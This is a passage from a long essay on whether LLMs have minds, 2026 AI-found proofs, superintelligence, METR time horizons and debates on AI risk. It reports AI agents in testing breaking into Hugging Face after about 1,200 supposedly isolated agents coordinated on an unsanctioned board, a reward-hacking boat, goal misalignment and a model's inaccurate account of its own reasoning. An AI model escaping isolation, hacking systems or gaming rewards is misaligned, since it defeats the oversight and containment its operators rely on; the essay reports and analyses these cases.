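Similarly, if a student passed all of a tutor's arithmetic tests but did no better than chance on anyone else's, the tutor would conclude that the student had probably memorised the answers.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept the pattern of reasoning but question how people apply it. LLMs became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". The word may reach the model as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues regard this failure as closer to a problem of perception than of thought.

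Bayes' rule shows how much such a failure should count. Let *C* mean that the model can count and *F* that it fails:

$$\frac{P(C\mid F)}{P(\text{not }C\mid F)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(F\mid C)}{P(F\mid \text{not }C)}$$

Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can count letters. If tokens hide the letters, a model that can count might fail 90% of the time and one that can't might fail 95% of the time, so a failure lowers the probability that the model can count from 50% to about 49%. If the tester types the word with spaces between the letters, a model that can count might fail only 2% of the time and one that can't might fail 80% of the time, so a failure lowers the probability from 50% to about 2%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the tester should try the spaced version before drawing a conclusion.

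People also make odd mistakes, and we still consider them able to reason. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", though the Ark was Noah's. Early and small LLMs often did the same. In an old riddle, a crash kills a boy's father, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is "my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some LLMs still gave that answer when the user changed the riddle so that the mother had died in the crash. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that people may be less prone to this mistake, but think it has the same cause, a learned answer given too quickly.

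They raise two further difficulties. A tester who wants to rule out memorised answers needs new questions, but nobody has settled how different a question must be to count as new. There is also no agreement on what counts as part of a capability. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against their beliefs. If a theory counted that discomfort as part of belief, then any system that lacked it would have no beliefs under that theory.

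The danger is that a defender can find an excuse for every failure. An excuse deserves weight only if it predicts something. The one about tokens, for example, predicts that a model will count letters better when they are spaced out. Excuses also don't help users much. If the assistant gives the woman on warfarin a wrong answer, it makes no difference to her whether it lacked the ability or failed to use it.

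### Arguing from origins

The etiological strategy starts from causes instead of mistakes. Etiology is the study of causes, and the arguments appeal either to how a model learned or to how it works. Some conclude that a mental explanation is unnecessary, others that it is impossible. Grzankowski and colleagues give an example of each combination:

| Appeal to | A mental explanation is unnecessary | A mental explanation is impossible |
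|---|---|---|
| Training | A model reports feelings because its training text is full of such reports. | A model cannot understand meaning because it never learned by communicating with speakers. |
| Mechanism | A model seems to assert beliefs, but token prediction fully explains its assertions. | A model cannot feel pain because matrix multiplication has no body. |

To show that a mental explanation is unnecessary, the deflationist needs a better explanation that competes with it. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that the usual candidates do compete. A neurologist can explain why a man reached for a glass without disproving that he was thirsty. Token prediction is also a general description that covers many particular tasks. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model must either do what amounts to simple logic or have memorised the line.

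The mechanical explanation, that a model multiplies matrices, has the advantage of assuming less, but it is not clearly better. It fits every possible output equally well, so it cannot predict which one the model will produce. Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to see whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. If a model passes because it can represent other people's beliefs, it should also pass quite different tests of the same ability, whereas knowing that it multiplies matrices gives no reason to expect either a pass or a failure.

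A deflationist can make a stronger argument by proposing that the model matches superficial patterns, which predicts that it will fail when someone rewords the test. The philosophers reply, correctly, that this is a separate hypothesis and doesn't follow from token prediction. The deflationist can still adopt it, and the dispute then depends on experiments rather than on the word "just".

A deflationist who says a mental explanation is impossible has to show that minds require something LLMs lack. LLMs have no bodies, but scientists disagree about whether consciousness requires one. Bender and colleagues claim that LLMs have no model of the reader's mind, but post-training rewards answers that people like, and a model of what people want would help LLMs produce them.

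The deflationists' strongest case is about consciousness. A model trained on countless descriptions of pain and joy would produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this explanation probably competes with the explanation that the model has feelings, and is complete. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59 also supports the deflationists' case. If a model can draw on textbooks to describe its own arithmetic, it can also draw on novels to describe its feelings. Such reports are therefore poor evidence that a model has feelings, though this doesn't show that it has none.

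The philosophers end with a position they call modest inflationism. It allows people to attribute a mental state to an LLM if the LLM meets a plausible, undemanding account of that state. On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account, for example, to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in causing behaviour, and an LLM might have such states. Consciousness demands much more, so they advise caution about attributing it. Critics could object that the claim is trivial, since anyone can set the requirements for belief low enough for a machine to qualify. The philosophers answer that the undemanding definition describes a real kind of mental state, though human belief may involve more.

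They also treat people's readiness to describe chatbots in mental terms as some evidence of what those terms mean. That seems an unreliable starting point, since 45% of American adults in Mishra's data thought a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. But researchers can apply Fodor's condition without relying on popular opinion. Claude's internal feature for "the sum is near 92" has content and affects the answer, so it is at least a candidate for a very thin kind of belief.

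### A chess engine

A chess engine is plainly an algorithm. A traditional engine lists the legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions it reaches and works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. For one move *m* and one reply *r*, the value of a position *s* is

$$V(s)=\max_{m}\min_{r}\,\text{score}(s,m,r)$$

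Say one move leads to a score of +3 or −5, depending on the opponent's reply, and a second leads to +1 or 0. The engine picks the second move, which guarantees at least 0, because a good opponent would answer the first with the reply worth −5.

IBM's Deep Blue, built on this principle, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, though none of its programmers could have done so. Free chess engines now play far better than any human. Being an algorithm therefore does not by itself prevent a system from beating the best people, and the skill of its makers does not limit its own.

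Chess is a favourable case, since the rules never change and everyone agrees who won. It also gives inflationists little support, because a system can be superhuman at a task without that being evidence that it has a mind. Few people think an engine understands chess as Kasparov does, and Grzankowski and colleagues mention chess computers only as something that a very permissive theory would credit with beliefs.

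### The proofs of November 2026

LLM-based systems have made discoveries that mathematicians had sought for years. These results count against an objection a critic might raise, that discovery is different from playing chess because chess engines don't discover theorems.

On 6 November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) published *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*. Its research system, which ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model, had found the proof. The company also released a complete version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

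Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture in the late 2000s. It concerns polynomials that take a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and return a number between 0 and 1. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any one term. They conjectured that if the degree is low and the output varies substantially, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on the output. The condition about variation excludes cases such as the average of *n* random bits. When *n* is large, each bit has little influence on the average, but the average also hardly varies, since its variance is only 1/(4*n*).

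The two researchers had already shown that the conjecture implies a limit on quantum computers. On yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer can't use vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer, except on a small share of inputs. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, points out that most experts didn't expect such speedups to exist and that the result changes nothing about how to build quantum computers. The conjecture was still hard to prove, and in 2019 he had blogged about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

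Two weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the prime numbers. Write π(*x*) for the number of primes up to *x*, and Li(*x*) for a smooth formula that estimates it. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for some constant *K* and all large *x*,

$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{Li}(x)|\le K\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

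There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the formula overestimates this by about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*.

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to check by reading. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers checked it instead. Experts had already vetted the Lean statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT records in his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he used Claude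 Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run many of the checks. The results came from the checkers, so they didn't depend on Claude's opinion of its own work.

These results refute the claim that an LLM can only give back what people have already written. Nobody had a proof for the model to memorise, so these problems were new enough to test the claim. A third result is even stronger evidence. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about $n^{\omega}$ steps by the best possible method, and for decades nobody knew ω. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. In November OpenAI's AI proved that it is exactly 9/4, whereas a system that could only repeat expert opinion would have favoured 2.

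The proofs also show why it is risky to infer a model's limits from its failures. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, although Anthropic reported that it produced a new result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* was accurate when it appeared, but anyone who took the failure as a limit on LLMs in general would have been shown to be wrong within three months.

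### What deflationists can still say

One reply is that people did the important part. Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives this some support. Alpöge had Claude work with him on combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and he guided them to the right analogous problem. But he also says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and describes dozens of its suggestions that left him in awe. The Riemann proof is evidence of what a very good mathematician and a model can do together. The reply is weaker against PSI's proof, because people built the system but the system found the argument during its own run.

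A more interesting reply is that the model may only produce plausible fragments in enormous numbers, and that it succeeds because Lean rejects the bad ones. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and a program checks it only at the end. A generator that gets each step right 90% of the time would need more than 10⁴⁵ attempts on average. At 99%, it would need about 23,000. Checking the proof in small parts greatly reduces the number of attempts, but the generator must still propose the right steps often enough, because a checker can only reject steps. Calling this parrotry would extend the word to most of what people meant by mathematical reasoning.

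Relying on a checker does limit how far the result extends. A mathematician can safely discard a thousand failed proofs, but the woman on warfarin gets one answer and has no proof checker like Lean to verify it. Success on problems with a reliable check is therefore weak evidence about the quality of advice that nobody can check.

Understanding is harder to settle, partly because people expect someone who understands a proof to explain it and use its ideas elsewhere, as well as get it right. Alpöge tried to produce a version of the Riemann proof for human readers. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), the version passed 250,000 pages before Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

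The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had a similar experience with one of the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. It was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked on for years and which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In texts that her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she complained of irrelevant citations and said the paper was impossible to read without AI help. Yet when she asked OpenAI's Astra model for a clear statement of what one part of the proof achieved, it pieced one together from claims scattered through the paper.

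The models could prove things that they explained very badly in their papers, and one of them could explain more when an expert asked the right question. A human mathematician with that record would puzzle her colleagues, but they would not say she understood nothing. Whether the models experience anything is a separate question, and the proofs give no evidence about it because Lean accepts or rejects code regardless of what produced it.

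## What it means to call a model superintelligent

The idea of a superintelligent machine is older than language models. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

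In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the more common definition, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in virtually all domains of interest. He did not specify what the intellect is made of or whether it feels anything. It might think no better than a clever person but far faster, or consist of many lesser minds that together outperform any human organisation.

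Good and Bostrom both required a superintelligence to have broad abilities. It has to perform far better than the best human in nearly every domain, including domains for which nobody has a good test. A chess engine doesn't qualify, because it beats the best human at chess but has no ability at all in most other domains.

### Ability and authority

People sometimes hear "superintelligent" as a reason to do what the machine recommends. That is a further claim, and ability alone doesn't support it.

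Suppose a father is teaching his eight-year-old daughter chess, and a free engine on his phone can show him stronger moves than any human could find. If he plays them, she will lose quickly every evening and give up the game. The engine's moves are correct for winning, but he is trying to teach her. If he were analysing a grandmaster's game, he would be right to defer to the engine, because he would want to know the strongest moves and its record shows that it can find them.

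A machine that was better than people at everything wouldn't automatically deserve deference either. A superintelligent adviser working for a drug company might be very good at serving the company, and the better it was at persuasion, the less a patient could conclude from being persuaded. Good's condition that the machine be docile suggests that he saw this problem.

Some decisions also belong to people for reasons unrelated to skill. If a town has to choose between closing a school and raising taxes, a model may predict enrolment better than any resident. The council should probably use the prediction, but no forecast can override the residents' claim to decide, because they have to live with the result.

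### Jagged ability

LLMs do very well at some problems and then fail at others that look similar or easier, which is why people call their intelligence jagged. A person who can do university mathematics can nearly always do a ten-year-old's homework, but Melanie Mitchell (2026), who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, warns in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that this sort of inference fails for LLMs.

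One of her examples is a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. Researchers at Apple added the remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average, which doesn't affect the answer. Every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this.

Mitchell also describes how a good score can mislead. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems from before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that it had seen the earlier problems in training. A network that classified photographs of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions. Tests for people also rest on hidden assumptions, such as the bar examiners'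 assumption that candidates had not memorised large parts of the internet.

Most of these cases involve old models, and memorisation cannot explain the proofs of 2026. Mitchell suggests that LLMs are inconsistent because they learn from language alone, whereas people have bodies, explore the world and care about what happens. That may be true, but it isn't obvious why having a body would help someone ignore an irrelevant remark about small kiwis. Her observation that LLMs are inconsistent doesn't depend on this explanation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who is much more optimistic about what models can learn from text, also thinks they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

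A model can be superintelligent and still be jagged, meaning much better at some tasks than others. Suppose the best people score 10 on each of three tasks and a model scores 40, 12 and 6. Despite the 40, the model is not superintelligent, because the best people beat it on the third task. If its successor triples every score, it gets 120, 36 and 18, which beats the best people on all three tasks even though the differences between its scores have grown. People who conclude from the 6 that LLMs can never be superintelligent are assuming that later models won't score higher.

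### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in a unit that is easy to picture. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have models attempt the same tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. The curve behind this has roughly the form

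$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

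A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish much sooner. It doesn't mean that the model can be left alone with a three-day job. If β = 1, a round number chosen to make the arithmetic easy, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of *h*/4, a little under seven hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of *h*/99, about 16 minutes. A real curve would give other figures and would be unreliable far from the data, but an employer who needs work to be right nearly every time should expect a horizon far shorter than 27 hours.

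The rate of growth is more certain than the number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. ErnestScribbler also notes that the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't rule out.

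The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for the systems than tasks that take 30. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This can't explain the recent growth in time horizons, because the best models were already past 30 minutes by March 2025.

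The subject of a task matters more than any of these corrections. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision was poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. These figures are almost a year old, and the models have improved since, but the differences show that quoting one horizon for all tasks would be misleading.

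### Work that is hard to score

METR's main tasks have answers that a program can check, and developers can most easily train a model on tasks of this kind. A program can't check the choice of a new research direction, or can do so only years later.

METR therefore added tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), an account of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. Models were asked to design a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR still saw progress in designing evaluations, rating recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks that call for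 judgement to remain hard to establish.

Several other groups have found the same weakness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports giving six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models in the title, which top Epoch's index of general capability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between models' performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

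In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap by comparing data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's chart and general benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would be only about 18 months of progress. Naam argues that they are growing much more slowly, so the gap is widening. His comparison counts against the forecasts more than against METR, which measured and reported performance on particular tasks.

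A poor result on office work may partly reflect missing background rather than missing ability. A capable newcomer would also fail many tasks at Epoch in her first week, because she wouldn't know which spreadsheet her colleagues trust. Until someone supplies that background, though, the distinction makes little difference to anyone deciding whether to hand over the work.

By Bostrom's definition, no public model of late 2026 is superintelligent. The best ones are superhuman at a growing number of tasks with checkable answers, but they do worse than a competent employee at much of the work that is hard to check.

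### Clark's argument for fear

Jack Clark's speech of October 2025 did not depend on any model being superintelligent. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns the light on, the shapes are a pile of clothes or a lampshade. When people turn the light on now, Clark said, they find real creatures, and others are spending heavily to persuade them that these are only clothes on a chair. His reasons, put in order, are roughly these:

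1. People grow AI systems more than they design them. They set up the right conditions, and something grows that is too complex for them to have planned.
2. So even the makers can't fully explain or predict what the systems do.
3. As the systems get larger they become more capable, and they increasingly act as though they are aware of what they are.
4. They pursue goals that don't quite match what people want.
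5. They have begun to help build their successors.
6. People who call such a system "just a tool" assume that they have mastered it.
7. Calling these systems mere tools is therefore dangerous.

The list does not include sentience. A model that acts as if it knows it is a tool might be role-playing or have some real self-awareness, and Clark says his fear and his policies would be the same either way.

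Interpretability research supports his claims that models are grown and poorly understood. For example, nobody at Anthropic chose the method Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. But ordinary, useful tools can also be grown or poorly understood. Farmers grew wheat for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. They relied on experience of its effects, and took a long time to recognise some of its dangers. Our poor understanding of models is a good reason to test them and be cautious, but it does not by itself justify thinking of them as creatures.

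Clark's best example does not fit the word "creature" well. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game for points. Instead of finishing the race, the boat kept circling through the same high-scoring barrel, hitting walls and catching fire. Clark sees no difference between that boat and a language model trained on some confusing measure of helpfulness. The comparison gives good reason to worry about what training rewards. But the boat circled because that earned more points than finishing, which Dullien's view of a model as a function can explain without mentioning a creature.

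Whether the word "tool" is dangerous depends on what people infer from it. People call a chainsaw a tool without concluding that it is safe. Clark objects to the inference that "machines are things we master", and he is right that this doesn't follow from calling them tools. He could have made the same objection without replacing "tool" with a word that suggests an animal's motives.

### AI as normal technology

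Six months before Clark's speech, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had defended the description he attacked. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they call AI a tool that people can and should keep under control. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't mean "normal" as an insult. They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it, so someone can accept the recommendation but doubt the prediction.

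Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on separating capability from power. Capability is what a system can do when somebody gives it a task, and power is its ability to change the world. People's power has grown enormously through technology and organisation while their brains have hardly changed. A very capable model with no bank account, no passwords and no permission to act has little power, so Narayanan and Kapoor want people to concentrate on what systems are allowed to do. In the world of advanced AI they describe, a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI.

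The distinction between capability and power is sound, but events in 2026 showed how quickly capability can turn into power. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. A system that can break into computers may be able to acquire power that its operators meant to withhold. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI's controls were poor and that they recommend better ones. The incident still makes it harder to share their confidence that control needs no technical breakthroughs.

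Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". If people imagine intelligence as a single ladder with mice, humans and machines on successive rungs, the criticism is fair, and jaggedness is good evidence for it. It has less force against Bostrom's definition, which compares performance one domain at a time and is clear enough, though it may be hard to apply.

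They predicted that large economic and social effects would take decades, because new methods, the products that use them and people's adoption of those products each move at their own pace. The November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani keeps this argument and illustrates it with medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe.

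The November essay differs in tone from the one of April 2025, in which Narayanan and Kapoor rejected a "fast takeoff" and saw no need to plan for one. Now Kapoor and his co-authors expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and intend to measure whether AI is starting to automate AI research. They also point out that some of the industry's fiercest critics assume, like its chief executives, that a sufficiently capable system will overcome every obstacle. The disappointing results on real work support their view of the present but can't show how long the obstacles will last.

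### Newport's denial

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport rejects the prospect of superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) responded in September to Anthropic employees who had said that the AI they were building might kill billions of people. He argues that nobody knows how to create a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible. If it is, he says, it will require many key innovations, and making LLMs bigger won't be nearly enough. He says the companies avoid this problem by claiming that their models will work out the rest by improving themselves. Newport regards that as an old futurist trope, and links to Good's 1965 paper as its source.

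He is right that the companies have no design for a superintelligence. But they had no design for addition either, and models learned it in training. The lack of a design therefore doesn't show that developers will fail, though it gives no reason to expect them to succeed. Within two months of his post, LLM-based systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Those proofs don't amount to superintelligence, but they should make anyone less confident about how many innovations are still needed.

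On self-improvement he is partly right. Good's argument leaves out how hard each improvement is to find. Say that the first machine takes 12 months to design its successor, that each machine works *s* times as fast as the last, and that each new improvement is *k* times as hard. After *n* rounds, the next design takes

$$T_n=12\left(\frac{k}{s}\right)^n \text{ months}$$

If each round makes machines twice as fast and the next improvement twice as hard, every round takes 12 months and there is no intelligence explosion. If improvements get only 1.5 times as hard, the rounds take 12 months, 9, 6.75 and so on, so any number of them would fit into 48 months unless something outside the formula, such as a shortage of chips, interfered. If improvements get three times as hard, progress slows down. Good assumed in effect that speed would grow by a larger factor (*s*) than difficulty (*k*), but nobody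 has established that it will.

But self-improvement is no longer only a trope. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. After seeing these estimates, all the forecasters who contributed to the update concluded that 2027 would probably bring an AI system that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers.

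Outsiders can't examine much of the basis for that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even an exact figure would leave the main uncertainty, because doubling the speed of research once is little evidence of whether the added speed will make up for the next improvement being harder to find. So the estimate is evidence against Newport's dismissal, but it doesn't prove the forecasters right.

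Newport's account of the harm is more convincing. He blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI, which, according to him, took a common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran the agents with poor containment to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one finishes the course. His charge of negligence doesn't depend on the system being superintelligent. Clark could cite the same attack as proof that developers can't predict what their systems will do. The two explanations are compatible, because a company that can't predict its agents' behaviour has even more reason to contain them well.

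### Who gains from each description

President Trump proposed the term "super intelligence" at the United Nations in September 2026, the same month he ordered federal agencies to use it in writing. His order did not change the legal definition, so the name now covers systems that fall far short of Good's or Bostrom's definition. The name does not indicate what a system can do, but it may affect how impressive the systems sound to voters and investors.

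James O'Sullivan and Amber Sinha both argue that such language serves the people who use it. On 25 July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) quotes and disputes the remark. A company that wants to sell shares has an obvious interest in people believing such claims. The broad term "artificial intelligence" also helps, Bender argues, because grouping chess programs, protein models and chatbots under one name makes them look like a single technology that can do everything.

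Grand language can also shift blame from a company to its product. In an MIT Technology Review article on the summer's hacking incidents, carried in the Japanese edition as *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender (2026) argue that the phrase "rogue model" does this, when the real failure was one of security. They also played down that summer's mathematical results as less novel than they looked, but the proofs of November made that judgement hard to extend to the technology as a whole. Their point about blame still holds, because a company is responsible for securing its model however capable the model is.

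Comparing models to humans is also useful in court. Mitchell quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who defends training on copyrighted books by saying that he too reads textbooks and creates new knowledge from them, and she observes that nobody could make this argument about a library.

None of this shows that the claims are false. Clark works for a company that profits when people think its models are powerful, but the models might be powerful anyway. A more informative test is whether speakers accept the inconvenient consequences of what they say. Clark asked the public to force companies like his to share economic data, monitor harm to children and publish details about misaligned systems. Someone who only wanted to advertise would have little reason to ask for that, although a sceptic could answer that such rules burden small competitors more than Anthropic.

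Some companies also benefit from the phrase "just a tool". A seller can use it to pass responsibility to the customer, since people usually blame the user of a tool rather than the tool. A company that opposes special rules for AI can argue that ordinary software rules are enough. But the phrase doesn't always favour industry. Mitchell notes that people who see AI as a technological tool might regulate it like a medical device or a car, and makers of both face strict requirements. People who see a potentially rogue agent tend to want other measures, such as limits on the computing power used in training.

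Critics of the industry can also find the deflating description comfortable, because it gives them a reason not to plan for a technology that works. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the political left has persuaded itself to hate, mock and ignore AI, and so has left the debate about its future to the right. He quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who expects the left to regard this as "a generational mistake". Achiam's employer gains if people take AI seriously, so his remark deserves the same suspicion as Altman's. But if the left's critics are right about the technology, workers would suffer, because the politicians most inclined to defend them would have no policy ready.

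## When human words mislead and when they predict

People described computer programs in human terms, and worried about doing so, long before large language models existed. In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. It worked best when users talked to it as they would to a psychiatrist.

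In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained how the program did this. It searches a sentence for keywords, each of which has its own templates. "It seems that you hate me" fits a template for sentences in which "you" comes before "me". The program takes whatever is between those two words and inserts it into a stock reply, producing "What makes you think I hate you". It would treat "admire", or a nonsense word, the same way. Keywords are ranked, with "everybody" above "I" because Weizenbaum thought that people who complain about everybody usually have a particular person in mind. If the program finds no keyword, it prints something like "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark.

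The role of psychiatrist suits such a program well. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that she knows nothing about boats. Weizenbaum pointed out that users supply this assumption themselves, along with the knowledge and insight they then credit to the program.

Weizenbaum wanted to end ELIZA's effect on people by explaining how it worked. Once someone explains such a program plainly, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks "I could have written that". But according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, many users formed emotional attachments to the program and kept them after he had told them that it understood nothing. His secretary, who had watched him build it over many months, insisted that he leave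 the room so that she could talk to it in private. This doesn't show that she believed anything false about the program, since people also like to be alone when they write in a diary.

His remark also fits LLMs badly because nobody can look at the procedures an LLM has learned and think "I could have written that". The explanation of ELIZA was complete, so a reader could work out every reply by hand from the rules.

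### Names that assume the answer

Ten years after ELIZA, the AI researcher Drew McDermott accused his colleagues of fooling themselves. In a blog post about McDermott's paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, and of the same title, Paine (2009) explains that McDermott wanted to keep the field credible by stopping mistakes caused by sloppy thinking. One of these mistakes was the "wishful mnemonic". A mnemonic here is a name that a programmer gives a piece of code as a reminder of what it is for.

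In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) quotes McDermott's complaint that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to show. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

Mitchell found many later examples. An IBM executive said the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. The lead researcher on AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, said it "thought" it would win near the end of one match. Researchers also name tests after the skills they hope to measure. When programs beat people on a test of "reading comprehension", journalists wrote headlines saying computers were getting better than humans at reading, though a program could often score well by using statistical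 shortcuts in the questions.

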